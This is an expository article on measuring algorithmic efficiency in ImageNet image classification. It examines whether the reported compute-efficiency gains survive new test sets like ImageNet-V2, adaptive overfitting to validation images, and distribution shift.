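# Whether ImageNet efficiency gains hold on new test sets and under distribution shift

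## ImageNet, training compute and what it means for a gain to carry over

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. It was the basis of a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, and accuracy on it became the usual measure of progress in computer vision. The computation a network needs to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet has fallen steeply since 2012, and many researchers use that fall to measure how fast machine learning methods improve. This is valid only if the gains carry over to other pictures, datasets and visual tasks. If they come partly from years of tuning to one set of images, the true rate of improvement is lower.

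### The dataset and its scoring

The full ImageNet database contains 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The categories follow the order of WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. For the competition, the organisers picked 1,000 categories, or classes, and most people now use "ImageNet" to mean this smaller set. Since 2012 it has held 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and scenery, and include 120 dog breeds, which the organisers added to test fine distinctions.

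The organisers found candidate pictures by entering the class names into image search engines, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw each picture beside a definition of the class and voted on whether it contained the object. The organisers kept a picture if a convincing majority said yes, and gave it one label however many objects it showed. They collected the validation and test images in a later round of the same procedure and split them at random.

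The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each of the 1,000 classes from the pixels of an image. Training begins with random weights. The computer runs a batch of training images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and a training run may last dozens of epochs. After training, the weights stay fixed while the network labels images that were not used to set them.

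The two common scores are top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose labelled class is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose labelled class is among its first five. The competition ranked entries mainly by top-5, which partly allows for images that show several classes but have only one label. A photograph of a desk, for example, may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but only one counts as correct. Top-5 is a crude way to allow for this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while five plausible guesses that miss the exact breed count as wrong.

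Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of score. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% on the validation images for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and started the boom in neural networks. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy is 79.1%, which the best-known measurement of efficiency uses as its target.

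*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the competition's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. AlexNet's competition entry did better than 79.1% accuracy because it averaged several networks and several crops of each picture. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, but researchers kept using the dataset.

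### Counting training compute

A table of winning scores leaves out what each score cost. Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run uses, puts a number on the cost. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a simple formula:

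training compute ≈ 3 × (FLOP to process one image) × (images per epoch) × (epochs)

The factor of 3 arises because the computer runs each training image forward through the network to get the scores and then works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one.

For example, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count 0.77 billion operations per image for AlexNet and train it for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images. The training compute is 3 × 0.77 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would take a little over three days to do this.

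Such totals depend on how operations are counted. Some tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two. The difference cancels in the ratio of two networks' compute if the same tool is used for both. The total covers only the final training run, leaving out failed attempts and the search for a good design, which for some recent networks was itself a large computation. Faster or cheaper chips do not affect the total, because it measures operations rather than time or money. A fall in the training compute needed for a given result therefore has to come from better methods.

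### Why the rate matters to forecasters

Algorithmic progress means that better methods achieve more with the same amount of compute and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to observe it, either as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in the capability reached with fixed compute. Hernandez and Brown used the first on ImageNet and found that the training compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI, where they worked, compared the effect to inflation in reverse, since a unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so any comparison across years needs an adjustment.

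Anyone who forecasts AI has to make that adjustment for future years. If methods need less compute each year for the same result, a laboratory can train better models each year on a fixed budget, and better ones still if its budget grows. The rate of improvement also matters for regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors watching large computing sites for forbidden training runs would have to watch ever smaller sites, because as methods and chips improve, the same capability needs less hardware.

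Small differences in the rate compound into large differences in the forecast. The 44-fold fall corresponds to a halving time of 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a statistical model of many published ImageNet results and estimated nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over four years, the compute needed for a given result would fall 8-fold with a halving time of 16 months and about 40-fold with one of nine months. It would fall roughly 4,000-fold at the lower end of the interval and roughly 4-fold at the upper end.

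There may also be no single rate of efficiency gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and the measured rate depended heavily on which older model they used as the starting point. Although this work covers only language models, it suggests treating any efficiency gain as specific to the two methods and the performance level compared, until someone shows that it holds more widely.

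### The worry about one set of images

A score on held-out images is informative because those images were not used to develop the model. The competition organisers ensured this by keeping the labels of the 100,000 test images secret. Outside the competition, researchers found this inconvenient and used the 50,000 validation images instead, whose labels are public. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the normal practice. According to Recht and colleagues, most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind VGG, one of the most widely used networks of its time, reports using the validation set as the test set in most of its experiments.

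Kisel and colleagues report that the original ImageNet paper had over 76,000 citations by November 2024. Most of the citing papers did not propose a new classifier, but thousands of research groups followed something like the same process: they tried several designs and published the one with the best validation score, and the next group started from there. Each choice let a little information about the 50,000 validation images leak into the methods, without anyone having to cheat. Among many equally good designs, the one that scores highest does so partly because it happens to suit those particular images, and a field that always builds on the top scorer may accumulate these accidental advantages.

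Methods can become tuned to the kind of picture ImageNet contains, as well as to its particular pictures. ImageNet consists of web photographs that annotators voted to include, and more than a tenth of its classes are dogs. Methods developed on it might work well on this sort of photograph and less well on anything else. Testing them on new pictures from the same websites would not reveal this weakness.

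Either form of tuning could inflate an efficiency gain, even if it raised accuracy only slightly, because accuracy climbs slowly near the end of training. In Hernandez and Brown's run, AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the last 0.3 percentage points took another 28 epochs, almost a third of the total compute. If even a fraction of a point of a newer network's accuracy comes from its fit with the validation images, it may reach 79.1% noticeably earlier than it would have without that fit.

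### Four senses of carrying over

Whether the ImageNet gains "generalise" is therefore more than one question. A gain may carry over in four senses, which call for different experiments.

A gain can carry over to new images collected in the same way as the old ones. Testing this requires new images but no retraining. Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to build ImageNet-V2, a test set of 10,000 new images. A gain that depended on quirks of the old 50,000 images should shrink on the new set.

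A gain may also carry over *to images of a different kind*, such as drawings, blurred pictures or pictures of a chair lying on its side. The networks are still trained on ImageNet, and the images still belong to classes they were trained on. A gain can fail to carry over without any accident of selection, because the networks learned regularities of web photographs that these pictures lack.

When models are retrained on other data, the method has to carry over. A researcher takes the network design and training procedure, starts again from random weights, trains on another dataset and tests on held-out images from that dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, stress that this differs from most earlier studies, which re-tested networks trained on ImageNet and so mixed the quality of a method with the effects of its training data. They trained each design from scratch on a dataset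 as large as ImageNet, with unrelated classes and no human labelling. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, retrained 500 designs on eight other datasets, including images of coral reefs, skin lesions and power lines, and reached a less encouraging conclusion.

A gain on ImageNet may carry over to visual tasks other than naming an object, such as detection (locating every object in a scene), segmentation (determining which pixels belong to which object), counting and judging distance. Tuggener and colleagues note that the best design for ImageNet is not always the best base for detection or segmentation.

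Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly distinguish inferences from ImageNet scores to similar images, to other benchmarks and to image classification in general. Their second category, other benchmarks, includes both re-testing a trained network and retraining a method on new data. These should be kept separate because algorithmic progress is a claim about methods. Someone who applies an already trained network to drawings needs to know how well that network classifies unfamiliar images. A forecaster has more reason to care about retraining, since future models will be trained on different data anyway.

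An invented example shows how the four can differ. Suppose a new method saves computation by shrinking every picture early on, and very quickly learns whatever surface detail its training images contain. In ImageNet photographs that detail is texture, such as fur and bark. The table gives the compute each method needs, in arbitrary units. In every row the target is the accuracy the old method reaches with 100 units.

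| What the researcher tests | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Fresh photographs from the same sources | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Line drawings of the same classes | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Both methods retrained on drawings | 100 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Both methods trained to count small objects | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The gain holds in full on new photographs because they have the same textures. It almost disappears on drawings, which have no textures. The method itself does not require texture, though. When retrained on drawings, it learns pen strokes just as quickly, and most of the gain returns. On counting, the new method does worse than the old one because it shrinks images early and loses detail the task needs.

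The example also shows that "holding up" can mean several things within a single test. Every network might score lower on drawings than on photographs, and the efficiency gain could still be intact if the old and new methods lost accuracy alike. The ranking of the methods can also hold while the gain shrinks. On the drawings, the new method still comes out ahead, but its advantage falls from a factor of 10 to 1.25. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the evidence from ImageNet much stronger for rankings of models than for their absolute scores. A forecast needs a third quantity, the ratio of compute at equal accuracy, and a stable ranking shows only whether that ratio is above or below 1.

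## Efficiency gain at fixed accuracy

An efficiency gain compares the training compute of two methods at the same accuracy. Let C_old(T, a) be the least training compute with which the older method reaches accuracy a on test set T, and C_new(T, a) the same quantity for the newer method. The gain is

G(T, a) = C_old(T, a) / C_new(T, a)

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019. This is the value of G when the test set T is the ImageNet validation set and the accuracy a is 79.1% top-5. G may differ for another test set or accuracy, so a figure without its T and a is incomplete. Such incomplete figures are common. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the compute needed for "a set level of performance at image classification" fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, without naming ImageNet or the accuracy level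 in that passage.

The accuracy matters because the gain can vary with it. If each method is plotted as a curve, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal, the logarithm of G(T, a) is the horizontal distance between the two curves at height a. The gain is the same at every accuracy if the curves are parallel, and it grows with the target if they spread apart. Gundlach and colleagues found that the curves spread apart for two language model designs, the transformer and the older LSTM it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient error target and 29 times as efficient at a strict one.

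G has no finite value when the older curve never reaches a. AlexNet finishes training at about 79%, so it provides no baseline for measuring a newer network's efficiency gain at, say, 92.9%. Hernandez and Brown see this as the main reason their method understates progress. The method omits the advance that first makes an accuracy attainable, and they argue that such advances may be worth a factor of 100 or more.

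The ratio also doesn't measure the best accuracy a method can reach. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which the compute needed to score 50% falls over time while the best attainable score stays at 75%. Conversely, VGG-11, a small version of the VGG network, finished at 86.8% top-5 accuracy in Hernandez and Brown's runs, well above AlexNet's 79.1%. But it needed about 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach 79.1%, so it was less efficient than AlexNet as measured by G at that accuracy.

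### Counting epochs to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown trained most of the networks themselves, using example code from PyTorch, a machine learning library, and largely keeping its suggested settings. They scored each network on the validation images, using one central crop per image, and counted the epochs it took to match or beat their AlexNet's accuracy. They used this count instead of the full number of epochs in the formula for training compute. The 1.28 million images per epoch and the factor of 3 are the same for every network, so they cancel when AlexNet's compute is divided by another network's. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44.

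The table lists the networks that set a new record for low compute, with the dates OpenAI assigned. The total gain is the reduction factor for the number of epochs times the reduction factor for compute per epoch.

| Network | Date | Epochs | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
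| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Whether the gain carries over to other images depends partly on how much of it comes from less compute per epoch and how much from fewer epochs. Compute per epoch depends on the network's design and on the size and number of the images, so it would be the same for any dataset with the same number and size of images. The number of epochs depends on how quickly the network learns to classify ImageNet's objects, and on the validation images used to determine when it has reached the target accuracy. Slightly more of ShuffleNet v2's gain comes from less compute per epoch than from fewer epochs. EfficientNet-b0's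 gain comes mainly from fewer epochs, and that number could change with other images.

The series also includes only the networks that set efficiency records. ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard reference network, needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, while Wide ResNet-50 needed more than AlexNet. A typical new network of those years therefore improved efficiency at this accuracy much less than the record-holders did.

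A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15 months over the 83 months between the first and last dates, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. OpenAI turned the table into a public record, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, and invited researchers to add models trained on no images other than ImageNet's. In June 2025, its last entry was still EfficientNet.

OpenAI estimates that training took 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0, where one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day. The appendix to Hernandez and Brown's paper lists figures in the same unit that are far larger than its own formula gives. They are too large by the same factor in every row, so the ratios are unaffected.

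To test whether the rate depends on the target accuracy, Hernandez and Brown also used ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy as a target. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger sibling of b0, reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of ResNet-50's compute, which they convert to a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for their original target. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of about 23. A 23-fold gain over the same period would mean a doubling roughly every year.

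Teams in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training to the same target by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. That reduction comes from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware as well as better methods, which is why Hernandez and Brown count operations.

### How far the 44 can move

AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold, not 44-fold, if its designers had stopped there. The doubling time is less sensitive. Dividing the same 83 months by the number of doublings gives 17 months for a 30-fold gain and 15 months for a 44-fold gain.

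The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A common practice was to hold it constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold, which makes accuracy jump. Many of the networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they reported, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. They report no run of AlexNet with the smooth schedule, so it is unclear whether AlexNet would also have reached the same accuracy sooner.

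EfficientNet-b0's gain is also sensitive to its count of four training epochs. With three epochs the gain would be 59-fold, and with five it would be 36-fold. The count comes from an extra experiment in which the network's designers shortened the warm-up, an opening phase with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one. Network size affects efficiency too. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be for 79.1% accuracy, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency at that level rose 2.1-fold.

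They think 44 is on balance too low. AlexNet's designers had optimised it heavily for the accuracy it reached, while nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach that accuracy quickly. The AlexNet code they used also had better starting weights than the original. But their count leaves out the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the efficiency gains to sparser connections, better-proportioned networks, architecture search, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network during training) and residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers). They call these techniques relatively task-agnostic, which is a reason to expect the gains to carry over to other tasks. But they treat this as an open question and suspect that the techniques might help much less on some tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

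### A curve through published results

Erdil and Besiroglu collected about a hundred published ImageNet results, at most three per paper, without retraining any models. They estimated each model's training compute from its design or from the reported hardware and training time. They excluded re-implementations, whose scores they considered unreliable, and models from automated architecture search, such as EfficientNet. The exclusion of searched models alone cannot explain why they found faster efficiency gains than Hernandez and Brown, because efficiency in Hernandez and Brown's series still doubles about every 15 or 16 months without EfficientNet.

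Their model treats top-1 accuracy P as the product of a compute term and a data term:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two terms, too little compute or data limits accuracy, and adding more of the other cannot fully compensate. The year appears in both terms because better methods may get more out of each operation, each image, or both. Erdil and Besiroglu measure compute and images in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

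| Coefficient | What it captures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Compute term for AlexNet in 2012 | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Better use of compute, per year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Data term for AlexNet in 2012 | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Better use of data, per year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
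| β_data | Effect of more training images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet the model gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7% top-1 accuracy. Under the α coefficients, a year of progress adds 0.159 to C, and halving the compute subtracts 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Progress therefore makes up for the halving in 0.107/0.159 of a year, which gives a halving time of eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many resampled versions of their dataset and report a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

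The interval is wide because the data are limited. The fit has several solutions that are far apart and almost equally good. To keep the data coefficients from taking unrealistic values, the researchers had to add prior assumptions that pull all coefficients towards zero. They also had too few models from the early years to estimate anything but a constant rate of improvement, so their results cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses the nine-month figure as one of four estimates of efficiency progress. In its model of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or staff, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer.

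The same fit also estimates how much each cause contributed to the improvement in accuracy. Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes roughly 45% to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. These shares depend on which models are compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a later relative of ResNet, but only 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later model trained on far more images.

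The last version of the paper, from August 2023, keeps the earlier estimates and adds a warning against extrapolating the model. It still gives inconsistent figures for AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, 36.7% in the main text and about 63% in an appendix. The main text seems to report the error rate as the accuracy. AlexNet's own paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists a top-1 error of 36.7% on the validation images, which is an accuracy of 63.3%. That result is for an average of seven networks that also drew on extra training images. Recht and colleagues measured 56.5% for a single AlexNet. If the dataset behind the fit contains the 63% figure, it pairs the compute of one network with the accuracy of a seven-network average.

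AlexNet's compute is also uncertain. OpenAI once estimated it at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on two graphics processors running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed. That is close to the figure in Erdil and Besiroglu but almost twice what Hernandez and Brown's operation count implies. Such a discrepancy can distort a fit to a dataset that mixes operation counts with hardware estimates.

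### Why the halving time depends on the threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu object that a measurement at a single accuracy depends too heavily on the accuracy chosen. Early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so the measured gain is modest, but they might need arbitrarily more to reach a hard one, which makes the gain enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this in an appendix with halving times from their model.

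| Top-1 accuracy threshold | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving time shrinks about elevenfold from the top row to the bottom, with nearly all of the drop in the last row. This drop follows from the fitted coefficients. For a network trained on ImageNet alone, the data term in 2012 is 0.856, so no amount of compute could have taken the model's accuracy past 85.6% that year. β_year raises this ceiling slowly, and it passes 88% only around 2023. When the ceiling first passes a given accuracy, the compute required to reach that accuracy drops from infinite to finite, so the halving time is briefly very short. The 0.67-month figure results from this behavior of the fitted model near its ceiling and is not an observed rate.

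If β_year were zero, the accuracy ceiling would not change over time, and the model would give the same halving time at every accuracy below it. The interval for β_year includes zero, so this table is weak evidence for how strongly hard thresholds affect the rate on ImageNet. The argument that hard thresholds give faster rates is still logically sound, and the language-model comparison supports it.

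The table also undercuts one of the two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give for finding faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. They suggest that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold and therefore yields a slow rate, but at 60%, a little above a single AlexNet's accuracy, their own model gives 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. Their other reason is that better software libraries made hardware faster, which they say a comparison of re-implemented networks would miss. But a faster library does not change how many operations a network performs, so this could matter only for the models whose compute they inferred from running time. The two results probably differ mostly because both are imprecise. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16, as Epoch AI points out.

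*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further weakness of estimates from published results, in the context of language models. Researchers choose how much compute to spend partly according to how good their method is. If the better methods of a given year tend to get larger training runs, the fit attributes some of their quality to compute and understates progress, while smaller runs for better methods lead it to overstate progress. Both seem plausible in vision, since some teams designed networks to use little compute and others scaled up whatever worked best. Retraining old and new networks under similar conditions largely avoids this problem.

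### One measure of performance in both studies

Both studies measure performance only as accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown scored their networks on the validation images. Erdil and Besiroglu say they use accuracy on the ImageNet test set, but they took their figures from published papers, which normally report validation accuracy. Neither study uses a second set of images that could show whether a score is inflated.

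How much an inflated score distorts G depends on the slope of the learning curve. Suppose the newer network gains s percentage points with each doubling of compute near the target, and b points of its validation accuracy are inflation. It then reaches the target b/s doublings too early, and the measured gain is too large by a factor of 2^(b/s). With one point of inflation, this factor is 1.15 if the slope is 5 points per doubling and 4 if the slope is half a point. Inflation in the older network's score makes the measured gain too small, by a factor that depends on that network's own slope.

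AlexNet's accuracy curve is very flat at the end, rising about 0.6 points per doubling over its last 28 epochs. EfficientNet-b0 passes 79.1% in its fourth epoch, presumably while still improving quickly, so inflation in its score should have little effect on the 44-fold gain. EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs to match ResNet-50 and was probably on a much flatter part of its curve. The efficiency gain at the higher accuracy is therefore likely to be more sensitive to inflation.

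In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, inflated validation scores affect the estimated rate of progress if newer models' scores are more inflated than older ones'. Starting from AlexNet, a year of progress in using compute efficiently raises the predicted accuracy by about 2.7 points. If tuning alone had raised validation scores by half a point a year, nearly a fifth of that improvement would be spurious, and the compute halving time from the central coefficients would be about ten months instead of eight. Inflation of the same size in every year would mostly change α₁ and β₁ and barely affect the rate.

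## Adaptive overfitting to the ImageNet validation images

Adaptive overfitting can make validation scores too high. It happens when researchers keep choosing designs and settings by their scores on the validation images. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the score may then keep rising after true accuracy has stopped improving. In ordinary overfitting, training fits a network's weights to chance patterns in the training images, such as a leash that appears in most pictures of one dog breed. Held-out images reveal this problem because the network does much worse on them, but adaptive overfitting makes the held-out images themselves unreliable.

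Some widely used code includes this kind of tuning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out that PyTorch's official training example scores the network on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the version that does best. The published code for several later networks labels the validation set "test".

In theory, reusing the validation images could greatly inflate ImageNet scores. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores, the largest error in those scores grows only like √(log k / n), where n is the number of test images. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be enough to score 257,397 such models to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. If each model may depend on earlier scores, however, the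 error can grow like √(k/n). For example, someone could make many models that guess at random, keep those that happen to score slightly above chance, and let them vote. The vote combines their small chance advantages on these particular images, so the combined model looks accurate without having learned anything. Leaving constants aside, 500 models could inflate a score on 50,000 images by ten points, and researchers have tried far more than 500 on ImageNet.

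### Three possible parts of a drop in accuracy

New images should reveal such inflation, but a lower score on new images can have other causes. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A_old be a network's accuracy on the validation images and A_new its accuracy on the new ones. Let A(P) be its true accuracy on the whole population of pictures behind the validation set, and A(P′) the same for the population behind the new set. Then

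A_old − A_new = [A_old − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(P′)] + [A(P′) − A_new]

The adaptivity gap, A_old − A(P), is how much tuning on the old images inflated accuracy. The distribution gap, A(P) − A(P′), arises if the new images come from a somewhat different population. The sampling error, A(P′) − A_new, comes from the random selection of the new images. With 10,000 new images, the sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so it cannot explain a large drop.

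Results from a single network cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, because nobody can observe A(P). A 12-point drop could come entirely from tuning, entirely from a change in the images, or from any mix of the two.

Comparing networks from different years can help show how much of the drop comes from tuning. Later networks were developed after more rounds of selection on the same validation images, so their adaptivity gap should be larger. If tuning caused most of the drop, later networks should lose more points than earlier ones, and a plot of new accuracy against old should follow a line with a slope below 1. In the extreme case, true accuracy would have levelled off years ago while validation scores kept climbing.

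### How Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2

Recht and colleagues copied the process behind the validation set, whose images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. (The training images came from several search engines.) They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, limiting the results to pictures from the year starting on 11 July 2012, the day after the final public release of the competition data. They extended the range to two years for classes that needed more images. They avoided ImageNet's own collection period because its creators might already have taken the best pictures, and because near-copies of old images would have been hard to detect. They sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

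Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed the candidates in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers mixed some of the old validation images into the grids so they could measure selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image, for both sets. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in roughly the same proportions. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old. The researchers also built two easier variants from images that more workers had accepted.

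Finally, they removed near-duplicates and checked every image by eye, replacing wrong or unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was final, so the existing networks could not influence the selection. They later scored a ResNet on the intermediate versions and found that the review had raised its accuracy by about four points, so the review did not cause the drop they observed.

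### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every network did worse on ImageNet-V2, typically by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the level of the 2013 competition winner, so the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation between the scores well:

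new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones.

| Network | Top-1 on validation images (%) | Top-1 on ImageNet-V2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
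| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

PNASNet, a 2018 design found by automated search, had the highest score on the original validation images. It leads AlexNet by 26.4 points on those images and by 28.2 points on ImageNet-V2. If five points of the original lead had come from tuning to the validation images, the lead should have shrunk to about 21 points. It grew by 1.8 points instead, but that is not much larger than the sampling error of the two new scores. This pair alone would therefore not establish a slope above 1, though the fit across all the networks is stronger evidence.

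Recht and colleagues also tested whether researchers had fitted a popular design, ResNet-50, too closely to the validation images. If they had, it should do worse on other images from the original dataset. The test divided 250,000 training images into five groups of 50,000 and trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out one group and replacing it with the validation images. Top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the original validation set, between 92.55% and 92.62% on the five held-out groups, and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. However, the training images come from partly different sources and may be slightly easier, which could hide a small inflation in validation accuracy. Researchers also choose settings that give fast training and high training accuracy, so they may have partly tuned the design to the training images too.

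The slope is also limited as evidence because nobody knows what it would be without overfitting. A strong network may lose fewer points than a weak one on harder pictures, as in a simple model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues sketch. A shrinking distribution gap could then mask an adaptivity gap that grew slowly over the years. PNASNet lost fewer points than AlexNet, but its error rate rose by 63%, compared with 29% for AlexNet. The experiment therefore rules out a large, growing inflation of accuracy much more firmly than one of about a point.

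An efficiency gain compares an old and a new method at equal accuracy, so the scatter around the line matters more than its slope. Networks with similar validation scores had similar drops, which suggests that different designs with the same accuracy on the old images have roughly the same accuracy as each other on the new ones. However, most of the newer networks in the comparison are far more accurate than AlexNet, so small modern networks provide the closest test of the 44-fold gain.

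### Three other benchmarks

Recht and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Training on it takes little compute, so many more researchers have tuned models on it, and adaptive overfitting should be easier to find there than on ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new test images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but the slope was 1.69, further above 1 than on ImageNet. The best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a simpler method that predates modern networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

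They also searched for better training settings for one VGG network on the new CIFAR-10 images. If its accuracy had dropped because its settings were tailored to the old images, this should have recovered much of the loss. The best new settings raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%, while its accuracy on the old test set was above 93%.

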